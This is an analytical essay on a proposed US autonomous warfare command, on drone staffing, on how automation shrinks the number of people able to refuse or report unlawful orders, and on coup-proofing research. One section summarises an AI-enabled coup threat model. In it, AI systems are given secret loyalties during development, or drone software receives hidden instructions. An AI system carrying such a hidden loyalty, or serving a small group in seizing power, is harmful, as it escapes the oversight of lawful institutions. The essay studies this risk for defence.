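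But the Ukrainian example supports only part of the plan. Ordinary Ukrainian brigades have their own drone units and use very large numbers of drones without waiting for the separate branch. That branch is also defending Ukraine's own territory against an invasion, so it doesn't have to divide its forces among commanders responsible for different parts of the world.

Arnold Punaro, a retired Marine major general who ran Sam Nunn's staff on the Senate Armed Services Committee, has drawn a parallel with 1986, when Congress gave special operations their own command and budget because the services had neglected them. The parallel has considerable merit, since cheap drones could suffer the same neglect, especially in a service whose leaders made their careers in fighters or submarines.

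The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) is more comparable to Special Operations Command than to the reforms of the Goldwater-Nichols Act. The act separated the services, which provide forces, from the combatant commanders, who employ them, while AutoWarCom might do both. The politics are also different. Congress imposed the 1986 reforms on a Pentagon that opposed them, and so could attach its own conditions. In 2026 the Secretary wants the new command and has a plan for proceeding if Congress does not legislate. Resistance from the services may justify a stronger drone command, but it does not show that its commander should also run operations.

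### Money, units and the services' share

Most of the $54.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Here’s what’s at risk if the Pentagon’s $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official defended this choice, saying it allows more flexibility over when to commit the money and suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology. Reconciliation may be reasonable for buying a first stock of drones, but a permanent command also has to pay for training, repairs, software and replacements every year.

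Lawmakers from both parties objected. *Pentagon's Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, told Hegseth he was concerned about the gaps that would open if the reconciliation package failed. Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, argued that regular funding gives the budget stability. Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, told Hegseth that the previous year's bill had left holds on vital programs for appropriators to fix, according to Defense One (2026). Defense One also reported that a senior House Armed Services Committee staffer said the committee had not hidden any reserve money in the regular budget.

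On July 15, House lawmakers proposed $60 billion for defense through reconciliation, $290 billion less than the President had requested, according to Hadley (2026) in *WORLD*. If Congress cut every item in the same proportion, the Group would get roughly $9 billion, about a sixth of the request but still some forty times what it had before. A supplementary bill for the Iran war could provide some of the rest, but it would almost certainly be much smaller than the original package, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. In late October, it was still uncertain whether Congress would approve the money to start AutoWarCom, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

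The other obstacle Myers identifies is force structure, the number and kinds of units that the services maintain. In October Hegseth said that each service would set up a component command for AutoWarCom, as Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Those headquarters and their units need people, and Congress sets the total size of each service. If four components took 2,000 people each, they would need 8,000 in all, more than the whole Cyber Mission Force. Unless Congress raised the limits, those people would have to come from existing ships, squadrons and battalions. A new command would need planners, mechanics, trainers and lawyers, even though drones need fewer operators than fighters do.

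The services also have a serious argument for keeping their own drones. An infantry company uses a small drone to look over the next hill, and a ship uses one to find a boat beyond its radar horizon. If a separate command owned the drones, these units might have to request them or might get machines designed for someone else's mission. Another section of the Senate bill, 921, seems to reflect this concern. It would have the Navy and the Air Force each plan to put most of their smaller unmanned systems under one accountable official, which strengthens the services as providers. Congress could therefore strengthen both the central command and the organizations that command is supposed to replace.

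Project Agincourt is meant to move purchasing decisions closer to the units that fight. In an open letter in October, West and Strasiser said they would measure success by how fast an operational problem gets a solution that works in the field, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Letting a battalion choose its own drone could answer the services' complaint, but it also means more people spending money quickly. Bot Mutiny reports that former defense officials and contracting experts told The Intercept the plans were ripe for waste and fraud. Even without corruption, the spending could be hard to track, since auditors already struggled to establish what special operations cost when only one command and the services shared the bill.

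In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) expects all of Hegseth's recent initiatives, some of which have support in both parties, to take a long time. October 2027 is an ambitious date for a command that still needs personnel and funding.

### Supplier, commander or both

The Senate text mainly centralizes supply. If Central Command needed the 300-drone strike under that arrangement, RASCOM would have bought and tested many of the drones, set their standards and paid for a subordinate headquarters in the region. The head of Central Command would have operational control and order the launch, but would depend on another four-star officer, the head of RASCOM, for the force.

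The Secretary can end this separation with a specific direction. If he puts RASCOM's commander in charge of the strike, the officer who judged the drones fit for combat also orders them into it. Central Command's head can object but cannot veto the decision. Special Operations Command works under a similar exception and has used it only occasionally, which is reassuring. Cyber Command's history is less reassuring, because Congress removed its default rule favoring regional commanders within about a year. Long-range drones that cross regional boundaries would give a future Secretary the same reason to ask for a change.

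The two jobs could also become separate again. Committee staff expect the services to take over force generation "sometime in the future", according to Novelly. RASCOM would then have less control over who joins its units and how they train, though it could keep its powers over doctrine, standards and testing.

The Pentagon plan's language goes further. Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", and a combatant command with service-like authorities is the natural place to do that. But he may only have meant that the people who use drones should work closely with the people who buy and build them, which would not require putting one officer in charge of all three jobs. The October letter's emphasis on frontline units fits this milder reading.

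On the evidence so far, the plan for AutoWarCom is firm on centralizing supply but unfinished on command. It would still bring the roles of providing and employing forces much closer together than the 1986 act did, because the buying, testing and software powers that Hegseth gathered in June could pass to an officer who already has legal authority to employ forces. The Secretary could transfer those powers by memo and put the same officer in charge of a strike with a second order.

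## How many people an operation needs, and what their consent is worth

An officer with every power described so far still needs people to carry out his orders, and any of those people can refuse. Staffing figures need careful reading because some cover the operators who fly or launch a machine, others the planners and analysts who find its targets, and others the maintainers who keep it working.

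### The people behind an unmanned aircraft

The Air Force's Reaper drone has no one on board, but keeping one over an area around the clock takes more than 150 people. Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, then the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, gave that figure in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Such a patrol generally requires three aircraft in the region and a fourth at home for training. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the number of people at 168 to 190, about 40 percent of whom work in the group that processes video and intercepted signals.

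The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, studied the staffing of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. According to Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems*, the panel found that one patrol involved 76 maintainers and 52 analysts, and that pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 percent of the total.

Each Reaper crew has one pilot and one sensor operator. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that the Air Force had too few of both between 2016 and 2019, and this shortage gave it a reason to have each crew fly more aircraft. In December 2023, a single crew in New Mexico flew three Reapers for about 30 minutes, but only through basic maneuvers, and takeoff and landing were done from ordinary control stations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* now lists control of up to three aircraft by one operator among the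 drone's capabilities.

Having one crew handle three aircraft saves fewer people than it seems to. Three patrols with 168 people each need 504, of whom at most 75 fly the aircraft or run the sensors. If crews always worked this way, those 75 would fall to 25 and the total to about 450, a saving of a tenth. The Defense Science Board warned against a "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine takes a person's place while the rest of the work stays the same. Growth in the Predator's data, for example, had raised the number of analysts by 30 percent.

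The Reaper may not be typical for much longer. Defense One reported in September 2026 that the Air Force had lost at least 45 Reapers in the war with Iran, about a quarter of the fleet, and was speeding up work on a cheaper replacement.

### Twenty planners in place of two thousand

Software has reduced the number of planners much more sharply. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, puts satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence on one map. It marks possible targets and suggests which weapons could hit them. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The Corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the one in Iraq drew on more than 2,000 staff.

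That comparison covers only the people who find targets, choose them and assign them to weapons. It leaves out gun crews, pilots, mechanics and Palantir's engineers. The exercises also ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas real targets may hide among civilians.

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told a conference that the total reached 13,000 targets in 38 days, Breaking Defense reported. That is about 340 a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The pace of the strikes is public, but the ratio of 20 people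 to 2,000 still comes from exercises.

Maven's user base grew from a reported 20,000 people in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. A small targeting cell can thus depend on a very large system. But most of those 100,000 people would not know what a particular cell was planning, so they add little to the check on that cell.

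In some of the steps that software removes, a person used to look at the material. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said in 2026 that people had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence to a crew. With AI "bots", nine people could lower its classification and put it in cockpits within two or three seconds, according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. He said the tool had saved many aircraft, which is a good reason to keep it.

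### Pilots, swarms and Ukraine's drone branch

In Ukraine, a strike by one small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by video, takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They include the pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides to attack. Drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war. Russia and Ukraine both use software to recognize targets or help with navigation, but CSIS judges that no country has fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone.

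Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, shows how much a small share of an army can do with drones. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, has said that it has about 2 percent of Ukraine's military personnel and inflicts about a third of Russian losses. Brovdi has an interest in promoting his branch, and it relies on other soldiers to hold the ground it operates from. Even so, 2 percent of a military of some 900,000 is about 18,000 people, far too many for one officer to choose individually.

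Swarm software lets one operator control more machines. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Ukrainian unit was attacking with small groups of drones that coordinated among themselves, using three people for a mission that would otherwise have taken nine. In American trials in 2021, one person supervised more than 100 air and ground robots by assigning tasks to groups of them rather than steering each one. Researchers led by Julie Adams of Oregon State University found that the work overloaded that person only about 3 percent of the time. Defense One reported that Special Operations Command's air component has aimed since at least 2023 to have one operator run a swarm launched from Reapers.

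| Activity | Operators | Planners and analysts | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Predator patrol, around the clock | At most about 25 | 52 | 76 |
| Maven targeting cell in exercises | Outside the count | About 20 | Outside the count |
| One Ukrainian first-person-view drone strike | Usually 2 | 1 commander | 1 engineer |
| Ukrainian mission with swarm software | 2, including a navigator | 1 | Outside the count |
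| American swarm trial, more than 100 robots | 1 | Outside the count | Outside the count |

The largest reductions in personnel appear in the rows that count only one kind of worker. People also had to charge the trial robots, carry them into place and collect them afterwards. But much of that work happens before an attack, when the people doing it may not know what the attack will be.

### How subordinates obstruct an order

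The human check is a subordinate's ability to notice that an order is wrong, question it, delay it, report it to someone else, or refuse it, and only refusal is open disobedience.

Noticing a problem with an order takes time and some knowledge of its purpose. A Reaper patrol's pilots and sensor operators stay in constant contact with coordinators, commanders, analysts and lawyers, according to The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015). Maven's users may have much less time. Probasco writes that Army leaders hope units will make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people divided these evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

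On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. The building had once been part of a military complex. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that American investigators determined the United States was responsible. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the software largely did what its makers programmed it to do and that the people using it may be unable to keep up.

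People made such mistakes before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. One CIA officer had doubted the location and phoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts now also have to know when to question a machine's recommendation.

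Delaying an operation can work when questioning it fails. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent special forces to the National Assembly, which had the power to end it. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, a staff officer at the capital's defense command, had no authority over the operation, but its helicopters needed his permission to cross restricted airspace over Seoul. He withheld it because nobody would explain the flight, which delayed the troops by about 40 minutes. When they arrived, their commanders did not carry out orders to drag the lawmakers out. Assembly staff barricaded the doors with furniture, and 190 members voted to lift martial law.

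The massacre at My Lai shows how much the reporting of a crime can depend on witnesses outside the unit that commits it. On March 16, 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers there. Some men in the company refused to shoot, but the killing continued because others were willing. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot from a different unit, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, got about a dozen people out and reported what he had seen. His report led a superior to halt the operation. The Army then concealed the massacre for more than a year, until Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier, wrote to members of Congress.

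A person who refuses an order outright can be severely punished without changing the outcome. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, declined to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed and imprisoned him, and his army took part in the killing that June under other officers. American soldiers also risk punishment, because military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it plainly directs a crime. A soldier who wrongly refuses a doubtful order can face a court-martial.

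### What a one percent chance of refusal is worth

In a simple model, an operation needs *n* people, each independently refuses with probability *p*, and one refusal stops it. Everyone agrees with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, so the order is blocked with probability 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 percent, a group of 200 blocks the order about 87 percent of the time, and a group of five about 5 percent. For five people to be as strong a check as 200, each would have to refuse with a probability of about one in three.

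The model makes large forces look safer than they are, because people do not decide independently. Suppose nine orders in ten raise no doubts, while the tenth alarms everyone and each person has a 10 percent chance of refusing it. Each person still refuses 1 percent of orders overall. But 200 people now block only about 10 percent of orders, and five people about 4 percent, because the orders that raise no doubts pass however many people see them.

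A commander can also choose whom to use. If he finds five people who would each refuse only one time in a thousand, the chance that at least one of them will block him falls to half a percent. He would struggle to find 200 such people, and if he did, the chance would still be about 18 percent.

Available substitutes do the most to weaken the check that refusal provides. With five spare people for a team of 200, it takes six refusals to stop the order instead of one, and the chance of stopping it drops from 87 percent to about 2 percent. The model overstates how easily the commander can replace people who refuse, because a spare radio operator cannot replace a tanker pilot.

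Finally, many people who work on an operation cannot stop it. If only one in five can, the consent of only 40 of the 200 matters.

| Assumption | 200 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refusal at 1% | 87% | 5% |
| Doubts shared across the group | 10% | 4% |
| People chosen for loyalty, refusing at 0.1% | 18% | 0.5% |
| Five spares for 200, one spare for 5 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Only one person in five can stop the order | 33% | 1% |

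When the commander has substitutes, shared doubt can make a team more likely to block an order, because it makes a lone objection less likely but many simultaneous objections more likely. A team of 200 with five spares blocks about 10 percent of orders if its doubts are shared as above, compared with 2 percent if people decide independently. About 20 people would refuse the alarming order, too many for five spares to replace. Xu was the only senior commander in his position to refuse, and his superiors replaced him. In Seoul, several officers held back on the same night.

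Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s suggest that refusal spreads. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level. When the volunteer had a secondary task and someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. The volunteers were civilians in a laboratory, so these rates do not carry over to soldiers. But the last result suggests that staff whose work is several steps away from the weapon may be less likely to refuse.

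The value of *p* also depends on the earlier steps. If people notice a problem in 20 percent of cases and refuse in 5 percent of the cases they notice, *p* is 1 percent. If a faster pace means they notice a problem in only 2 percent of cases, *p* falls to 0.1 percent, and 200 people would block the order only 18 percent of the time. Automation can therefore weaken the check even if the number of people stays the same.

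### Seizing power without accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extended this reasoning to whole governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, also discussed it in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). They point out that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A general needs soldiers, and a president staying in office unlawfully needs officials and police. Any of these people can refuse, and leaders know it. If AI systems can do these people's work, a small group no longer has to persuade them.

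The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally rather than the law or the institution. Someone with access to the systems during development could give them a hidden loyalty that later users do not detect. Or a small group could control AI that is much better at planning, hacking or weapons design than anything its opponents have.

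If a combatant command configured its own machines, its commander could have the drones accept orders only from his headquarters, which might look like a sensible protection against hackers. An engineer who prepares software updates could add a hidden instruction to thousands of drones at once, without the commander's knowledge. A command that got new planning software first could out-plan every other headquarters for some months.

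The argument is strongest for a force that does not exist yet. Today's attack drones can destroy a building or threaten a crowd, but they cannot arrest legislators, and Yoon needed soldiers because he wanted people carried out of a room. A group that took the capital would also need courts, banks and tax offices to follow its instructions. Davidson and his colleagues assume AI that could do much of those institutions' work too. They also point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in barracks, so the plotters would not have to automate the whole force.

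With a combatant command, an unlawful strike or the use of drones to intimidate people at home is a more immediate danger than a coup. Both could be done with far fewer people and without having to run the country afterwards. A President is best placed to order either one, because the commander would already be used to obeying him.

### Who would still be there to refuse

Most soldiers obey orders, which is a good reason to doubt that the human check was ever worth much. The men who refused at My Lai did not stop the others, and a realistic *p* for a routine strike abroad may be well under 1 percent. If so, automation removes little control over ordinary operations. But *p* could still be high in the cases that matter most, such as an order to act against one's own parliament. The prospect of refusal can also deter a leader from giving the order, and a record of obedience does not show how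 often that happened.

Automated forces still need maintainers and engineers. A Predator patrol depends on 76 maintainers, and a fleet that nobody services will eventually stop flying. But a technician who inspects a stored drone in March can't refuse an order that someone gives in June, because the work is already done.

A software supplier can object in advance, as the AI company Anthropic did in 2026. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude for language tasks. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful use", without the existing limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, while SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

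This refusal had some force, because a Pentagon official admitted that he could not easily switch to another AI model and said that the department would never again depend on a single one. The supplier was like a person without a substitute in the theoretical model, and the Pentagon responded by looking for substitutes. A supplier's objection can therefore delay a policy for months, but it is unlikely to stop a particular strike.

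The last reply is that the machines themselves could provide a check. A drone system can record who logged in, what they ordered and when, which is better evidence than a soldier's memory. Such logs would have made My Lai much harder to hide. But they help only if someone outside the command can read them and the commander cannot alter them, and they usually help after the attack. Engineers could also build machines that reject certain orders. This would restore a kind of veto, though its value would depend on who could change the settings.

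### The 300-drone strike, counted in people

The legal authority for the strike on enemy radars and missile launchers is the same whether crews or machines carry it out, but the number of people involved is very different. The estimates below are rough. The crewed version assumes 75 F-16s with four bombs each and about a dozen mechanics and armorers per aircraft. The middle version uses a Maven-sized planning cell and launches the Navy's 100 drones from a destroyer with a crew of about 300. The last version launches all 300 drones from containers on land that technicians loaded months before.

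| People needed on the night | Crewed aircraft | Drones with launch crews and a ship | Drones in prepared containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners and lawyers | 200 | 20 | 5 |
| Operators, including aircrew | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Maintainers and loaders | 900 | 40 | 0 |
| Rest of the ship's crew | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 410 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one person objects, at 1% each | Almost 100% | 98% | 10% |

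A single refusal would rarely stop the whole strike in either of the larger versions. A pilot who stays on the ground removes four of the 300 bombs, and a launch crew that walks away may remove 30 drones. Refusal would matter only if a large share of the crews joined in or the person refusing held a position like Colonel Kim's.

Reporting is different, because a single warning can be enough and the commander cannot cancel it by finding a substitute. A crewed strike takes many hours to prepare, and over a thousand people see some part of it. If one of them reaches a member of Congress or an inspector general, someone outside the chain of command may have time to act. With ten people and an hour's notice, a warning is much less likely and would probably arrive after the launch.

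The container version is an extreme case, and the American military has not shown that it can run a strike of this size with ten people. But a commander can move toward it through ordinary choices. For example, he could leave out the Navy's 100 drones, and then he would not need the ship's crew of 300. The strike would be a third smaller, and almost three-quarters of the people who might object to it would no longer be involved.

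## What divided and unified command do to the risk of a coup

People in a commander's own force can restrain him by refusing or reporting an order, and armed organizations he does not command can restrain him because they might fight him. Rulers have long divided armed power among separate organizations so that none can seize the state alone, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. It is one kind of coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to keep his own soldiers from overthrowing him.

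### How rival forces stop a coup

According to *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), regimes in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves by relying on people with special loyalties, building militaries parallel to the regular army, setting up internal security agencies and funding all of this adequately. The Saudi Arabian National Guard, for example, recruits heavily from tribes with old ties to the royal family and does not answer to the defense ministry. Such a force only has to hold off the few units close enough to reach the palace and the television station, not defeat the whole army.

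A small force can matter this much because most soldiers wait to see who is winning. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Officers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. Plotters therefore try to take a broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won.

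Senior plotters have an advantage because they can call meetings and issue orders that look routine. But they can still lose control of whether other soldiers expect the coup to succeed. In August 1991 the Soviet defense minister and the head of the KGB joined an attempt to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They sent tanks into Moscow, but the evening news on state television showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, standing on a tank and calling for resistance. The units meant to storm Yeltsin's headquarters held back, and the coup collapsed within three days.

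A simple calculation shows how a rival force can affect officers' decisions to join a coup. Let *p* be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. If he joins, he gains *b* when it succeeds and loses *c* when it fails. If he stays loyal, he loses *d* when it succeeds and nothing when it fails. He does better by joining if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b*+*c*+*d*). With *b* at 1, *c* at 3 and *d* at 2, he joins if he thinks the coup has a better than even chance. An officer in the ruler's guard has less to gain, because the plotters will probably disband his unit even if he helps them. If *b* is −1 for him, he joins only if he puts the chance above three in four.

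Counterbalancing could work by keeping *p* low, since the heads of separate forces seldom meet and can't easily plan together. It could also give some officers a reason to fight even when the plotters look strong. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that this readiness to resist mattered more than the obstacles to planning. Her case studies covered sixteen attempts, twelve of which failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. In one of them, in Kenya in 1982, air force men seized the radio station in Nairobi and announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi. The army and a paramilitary police unit retook the station within hours.

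This finding affects how one judges the Goldwater-Nichols Act. Putting several services under one headquarters makes it easier for their officers to plan together, including to plan a coup, but it doesn't give a Navy captain any new reason to want an Army general to rule the country.

### Fewer successful coups, but not fewer attempts

De Bruin's statistical analysis covers security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She compiled the data from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, media stories and other sources, recording who supervised each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She included rulers who counterbalanced but still lost power, whom many earlier studies had left out.

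Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. De Bruin found that counterbalancing lowers that rate but does not reduce the number of attempts, and that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. Soldiers resent a rival force that takes their money and status, and some attempt a coup before it grows strong.

A hypothetical example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his risk of losing power is 2 percent a year. He creates a new guard, which cuts the success rate to 35 percent but angers the army enough to raise the chance of an attempt to 6 percent in the first year. His risk that year is 2.1 percent. It falls to 1.4 percent only if the anger passes and the chance of an attempt returns to 4 percent.

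The evidence that new forces provoke coups is weaker than the evidence that counterweights defeat them. Rulers tend to create guards when they already fear a coup, and De Bruin concedes that her data can't rule out that this fear explains the link. The type of force also seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the next year, while presidential guards and militarized police showed no significant effect. Even so, the army and police overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966 after he built up a presidential guard.

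Other researchers disagree about how much counterbalancing achieves. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which used a global sample from 1961 to 2000, judged it effective, but the result depends on which forces one counts. Jin's *Coup-proofing* (2024) notes that Powell found no significant effect from the number of ground combat organizations, while paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and their success. According to Jin, Böhmelt and Pilster's *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (2015) found that dividing a military into rival organizations lowers the risk until there are two equally strong ones, and that further division raises it again.

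Holger Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that coup-proofing gives rulers time but leaves the general risk of a coup high. The economist Jerg Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, wrote that his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and he considers her findings consistent with that. On balance, there is a fairly good case that counterbalancing makes coups fail, but a poor one that it deters attempts.

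When a coup meets armed resistance, it may turn into a war. The Dominican Republic's 1963 coup was bloodless, but its 1965 coup escalated into civil war. De Bruin found that such escalation is uncommon but more likely where an armed counterweight exists.

### What coup-proofing costs in battle

Making it harder for an army to combine against its ruler also makes it harder for the army to combine against an enemy. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue that coup-proofing harms battlefield performance. Officers promoted for loyalty may lead badly, and units kept apart in peacetime don't learn to fight together.

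De Bruin credits Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* with showing this damage. The book compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq. Iraq is especially useful because Saddam Hussein changed his methods partway through the war with Iran. At first he restricted training, watched his officers closely and kept decisions to himself. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he let selected units train hard together and gave their generals more freedom. Those units retook Faw in less than two days in 1988.

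A ruler can avoid some of the damage by keeping his guard well armed and letting only the regular army decay. But Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and argued that leaders hesitate to send their best units away to fight when the risk of a coup is high, which gives rebels an opportunity.

The 1986 act did nearly the opposite of coup-proofing by putting units from every service under one commander and rewarding officers for working outside their own service. Incompatible radios, like those US forces had in Grenada, are the sort of weakness that a dictator who fears a coup creates deliberately. The United States had accepted many of the military disadvantages of divided forces while facing little danger of a coup, so on this evidence the reformers were right to give up some protection against a coup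 for more effective forces.

### A coup imagined in 1992

Charles Dunlap, an Air Force lawyer, thought they had given up something important. *The Origins of the American Military Coup of 2012* (Dunlap, 1992) presents his argument as a letter from a condemned officer to an old classmate. In the story, the President dies and General Thomas E. T. Brutus "persuades" the Vice President not to take the oath of office. Brutus then declares himself commander in chief to fill the vacuum, imposes martial law, postpones the elections and wins a referendum in which most voters stay at home.

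In the prisoner's account, Americans lose faith in elected government and turn to the military, the one institution they still trust. Troops patrol neighborhoods, treat the uninsured, teach in schools and repair bridges. Their officers grow impatient with how slowly democracy works. The officer corps recruits from fewer colleges and lives in comfortable isolation on its bases, so its outlook becomes more uniform.

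In Dunlap's story, the 1986 act provides the legal route to power. Congress credits it with victory in the 1991 Gulf War and builds on it in 2005 by making the Chairman a "Military Plenipotentiary" who commands every service. By 2007 Congress has also merged the services. The narrator regrets the merger because rival services used to expose one another's schemes, and he quotes *The Federalist* on the need for "opposite and rival interests" in government. Dunlap adds in a note that the act helped senior officers form cliques across services by requiring joint duty for promotion.

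Dunlap wrote that the scenario was "emphatically not a prediction", so the lack of a coup in 2012 does not refute him. But his warning rested on trends that can be compared with later events.

| Step in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only 38 percent of the electorate votes in the referendum of 2012 | More than half of voting-age Americans voted in 2012, and about two-thirds of eligible voters in 2020 |
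| The military is far more trusted than Congress | Still true, though Gallup's figure for the military fell from 85 percent in 1991 to about 60 percent in 2023 |
| Troops take over policing, health care, teaching and repairs | Troops have taken on more domestic work, mainly at the border and in some cities; civilians still do most of it |
| Congress makes the Chairman a commander | Congress widened the Chairman's advisory role but kept the ban on command |
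| Congress merges the services | Congress added the Space Force in 2019 |
| Officers come from fewer colleges | Harvard, Yale and Columbia agreed in 2011 to bring back officer training |
| A distracted military loses a war to Iran in 2010 | American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003 and hit 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran |

In *Civ-Milling About…*, the political scientist Robert Farley (2010) still recommended Dunlap's essay two years before the date of its imagined coup, but he noted that the services had not been unified and thought Dunlap had misjudged the military's symbolic place in American life. The part of the story that begins with the 1986 act has held up worst, since Congress had three decades to make the Chairman a commander and never did.

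Dunlap's prediction about domestic missions has proved more accurate. In 2025 President Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group that opposes such deployments, reports that the administration has also assigned active-duty military lawyers to prosecute civilians in cases with no military connection. Other military lawyers have become immigration judges. But in Dunlap's story ambitious officers take on more and more of this work and then turn on the politicians. Here an elected President gave the orders, so the danger is closer to a self-coup than to a coup by a general like Dunlap's Brutus.

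Some scholars also share Dunlap's worry about the officer corps. Many countries founded military academies to make their officers more professional, and *Pitfalls of Professionalism*, by Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, examines whether these academies can have the side effect of raising coup risk.

### How well the evidence fits the United States

Most of the research concerns countries very unlike the United States, where no government has ever fallen to a coup. Jin's sample of 76 countries between 1965 and 2005 leaves out long-term democracies. De Bruin writes that her book covers traditional military coups rather than self-coups, in countries with weaker norms against coups than America has. A student project described in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* found that the strongest predictor was the military's existing influence in government. A coup in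 the past five years added about ten percentage points to the predicted risk.

*Collections* (ACOUP, 2025), an essay on the American civil-military relationship, dates the first firm step toward the country's norm of civilian control to March 1783, when George Washington talked unpaid Continental Army officers at Newburgh, New York, out of defying Congress. *Why the U.S. Military Has Never Threatened Civilian Governance* (Voss, 2026) reviews a recent history of the relationship. A norm that has lasted this long probably does more to prevent an American coup than any arrangement of commands, but nobody can measure how much strain it would bear.

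The framers also wanted the state militias to be able to resist a federal army. In *Federalist* No. 46, James Madison calculated that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that the states could oppose it with nearly half a million armed militiamen. Comparing the number of men on each side no longer shows which is stronger if a small staff can direct thousands of drones.

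The militia's modern descendant, the National Guard, has about 430,000 members and normally serves under state governors. The United States therefore has trained soldiers with a commander outside the national chain of command, which many countries lack. The Guard is a better counterweight to a disloyal general than to a President, because the President can call it into federal service, as Trump did in California in 2025 over the governor's objection. Courts can limit this power, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court left in place an order that kept Trump from deploying Guard troops in Illinois.

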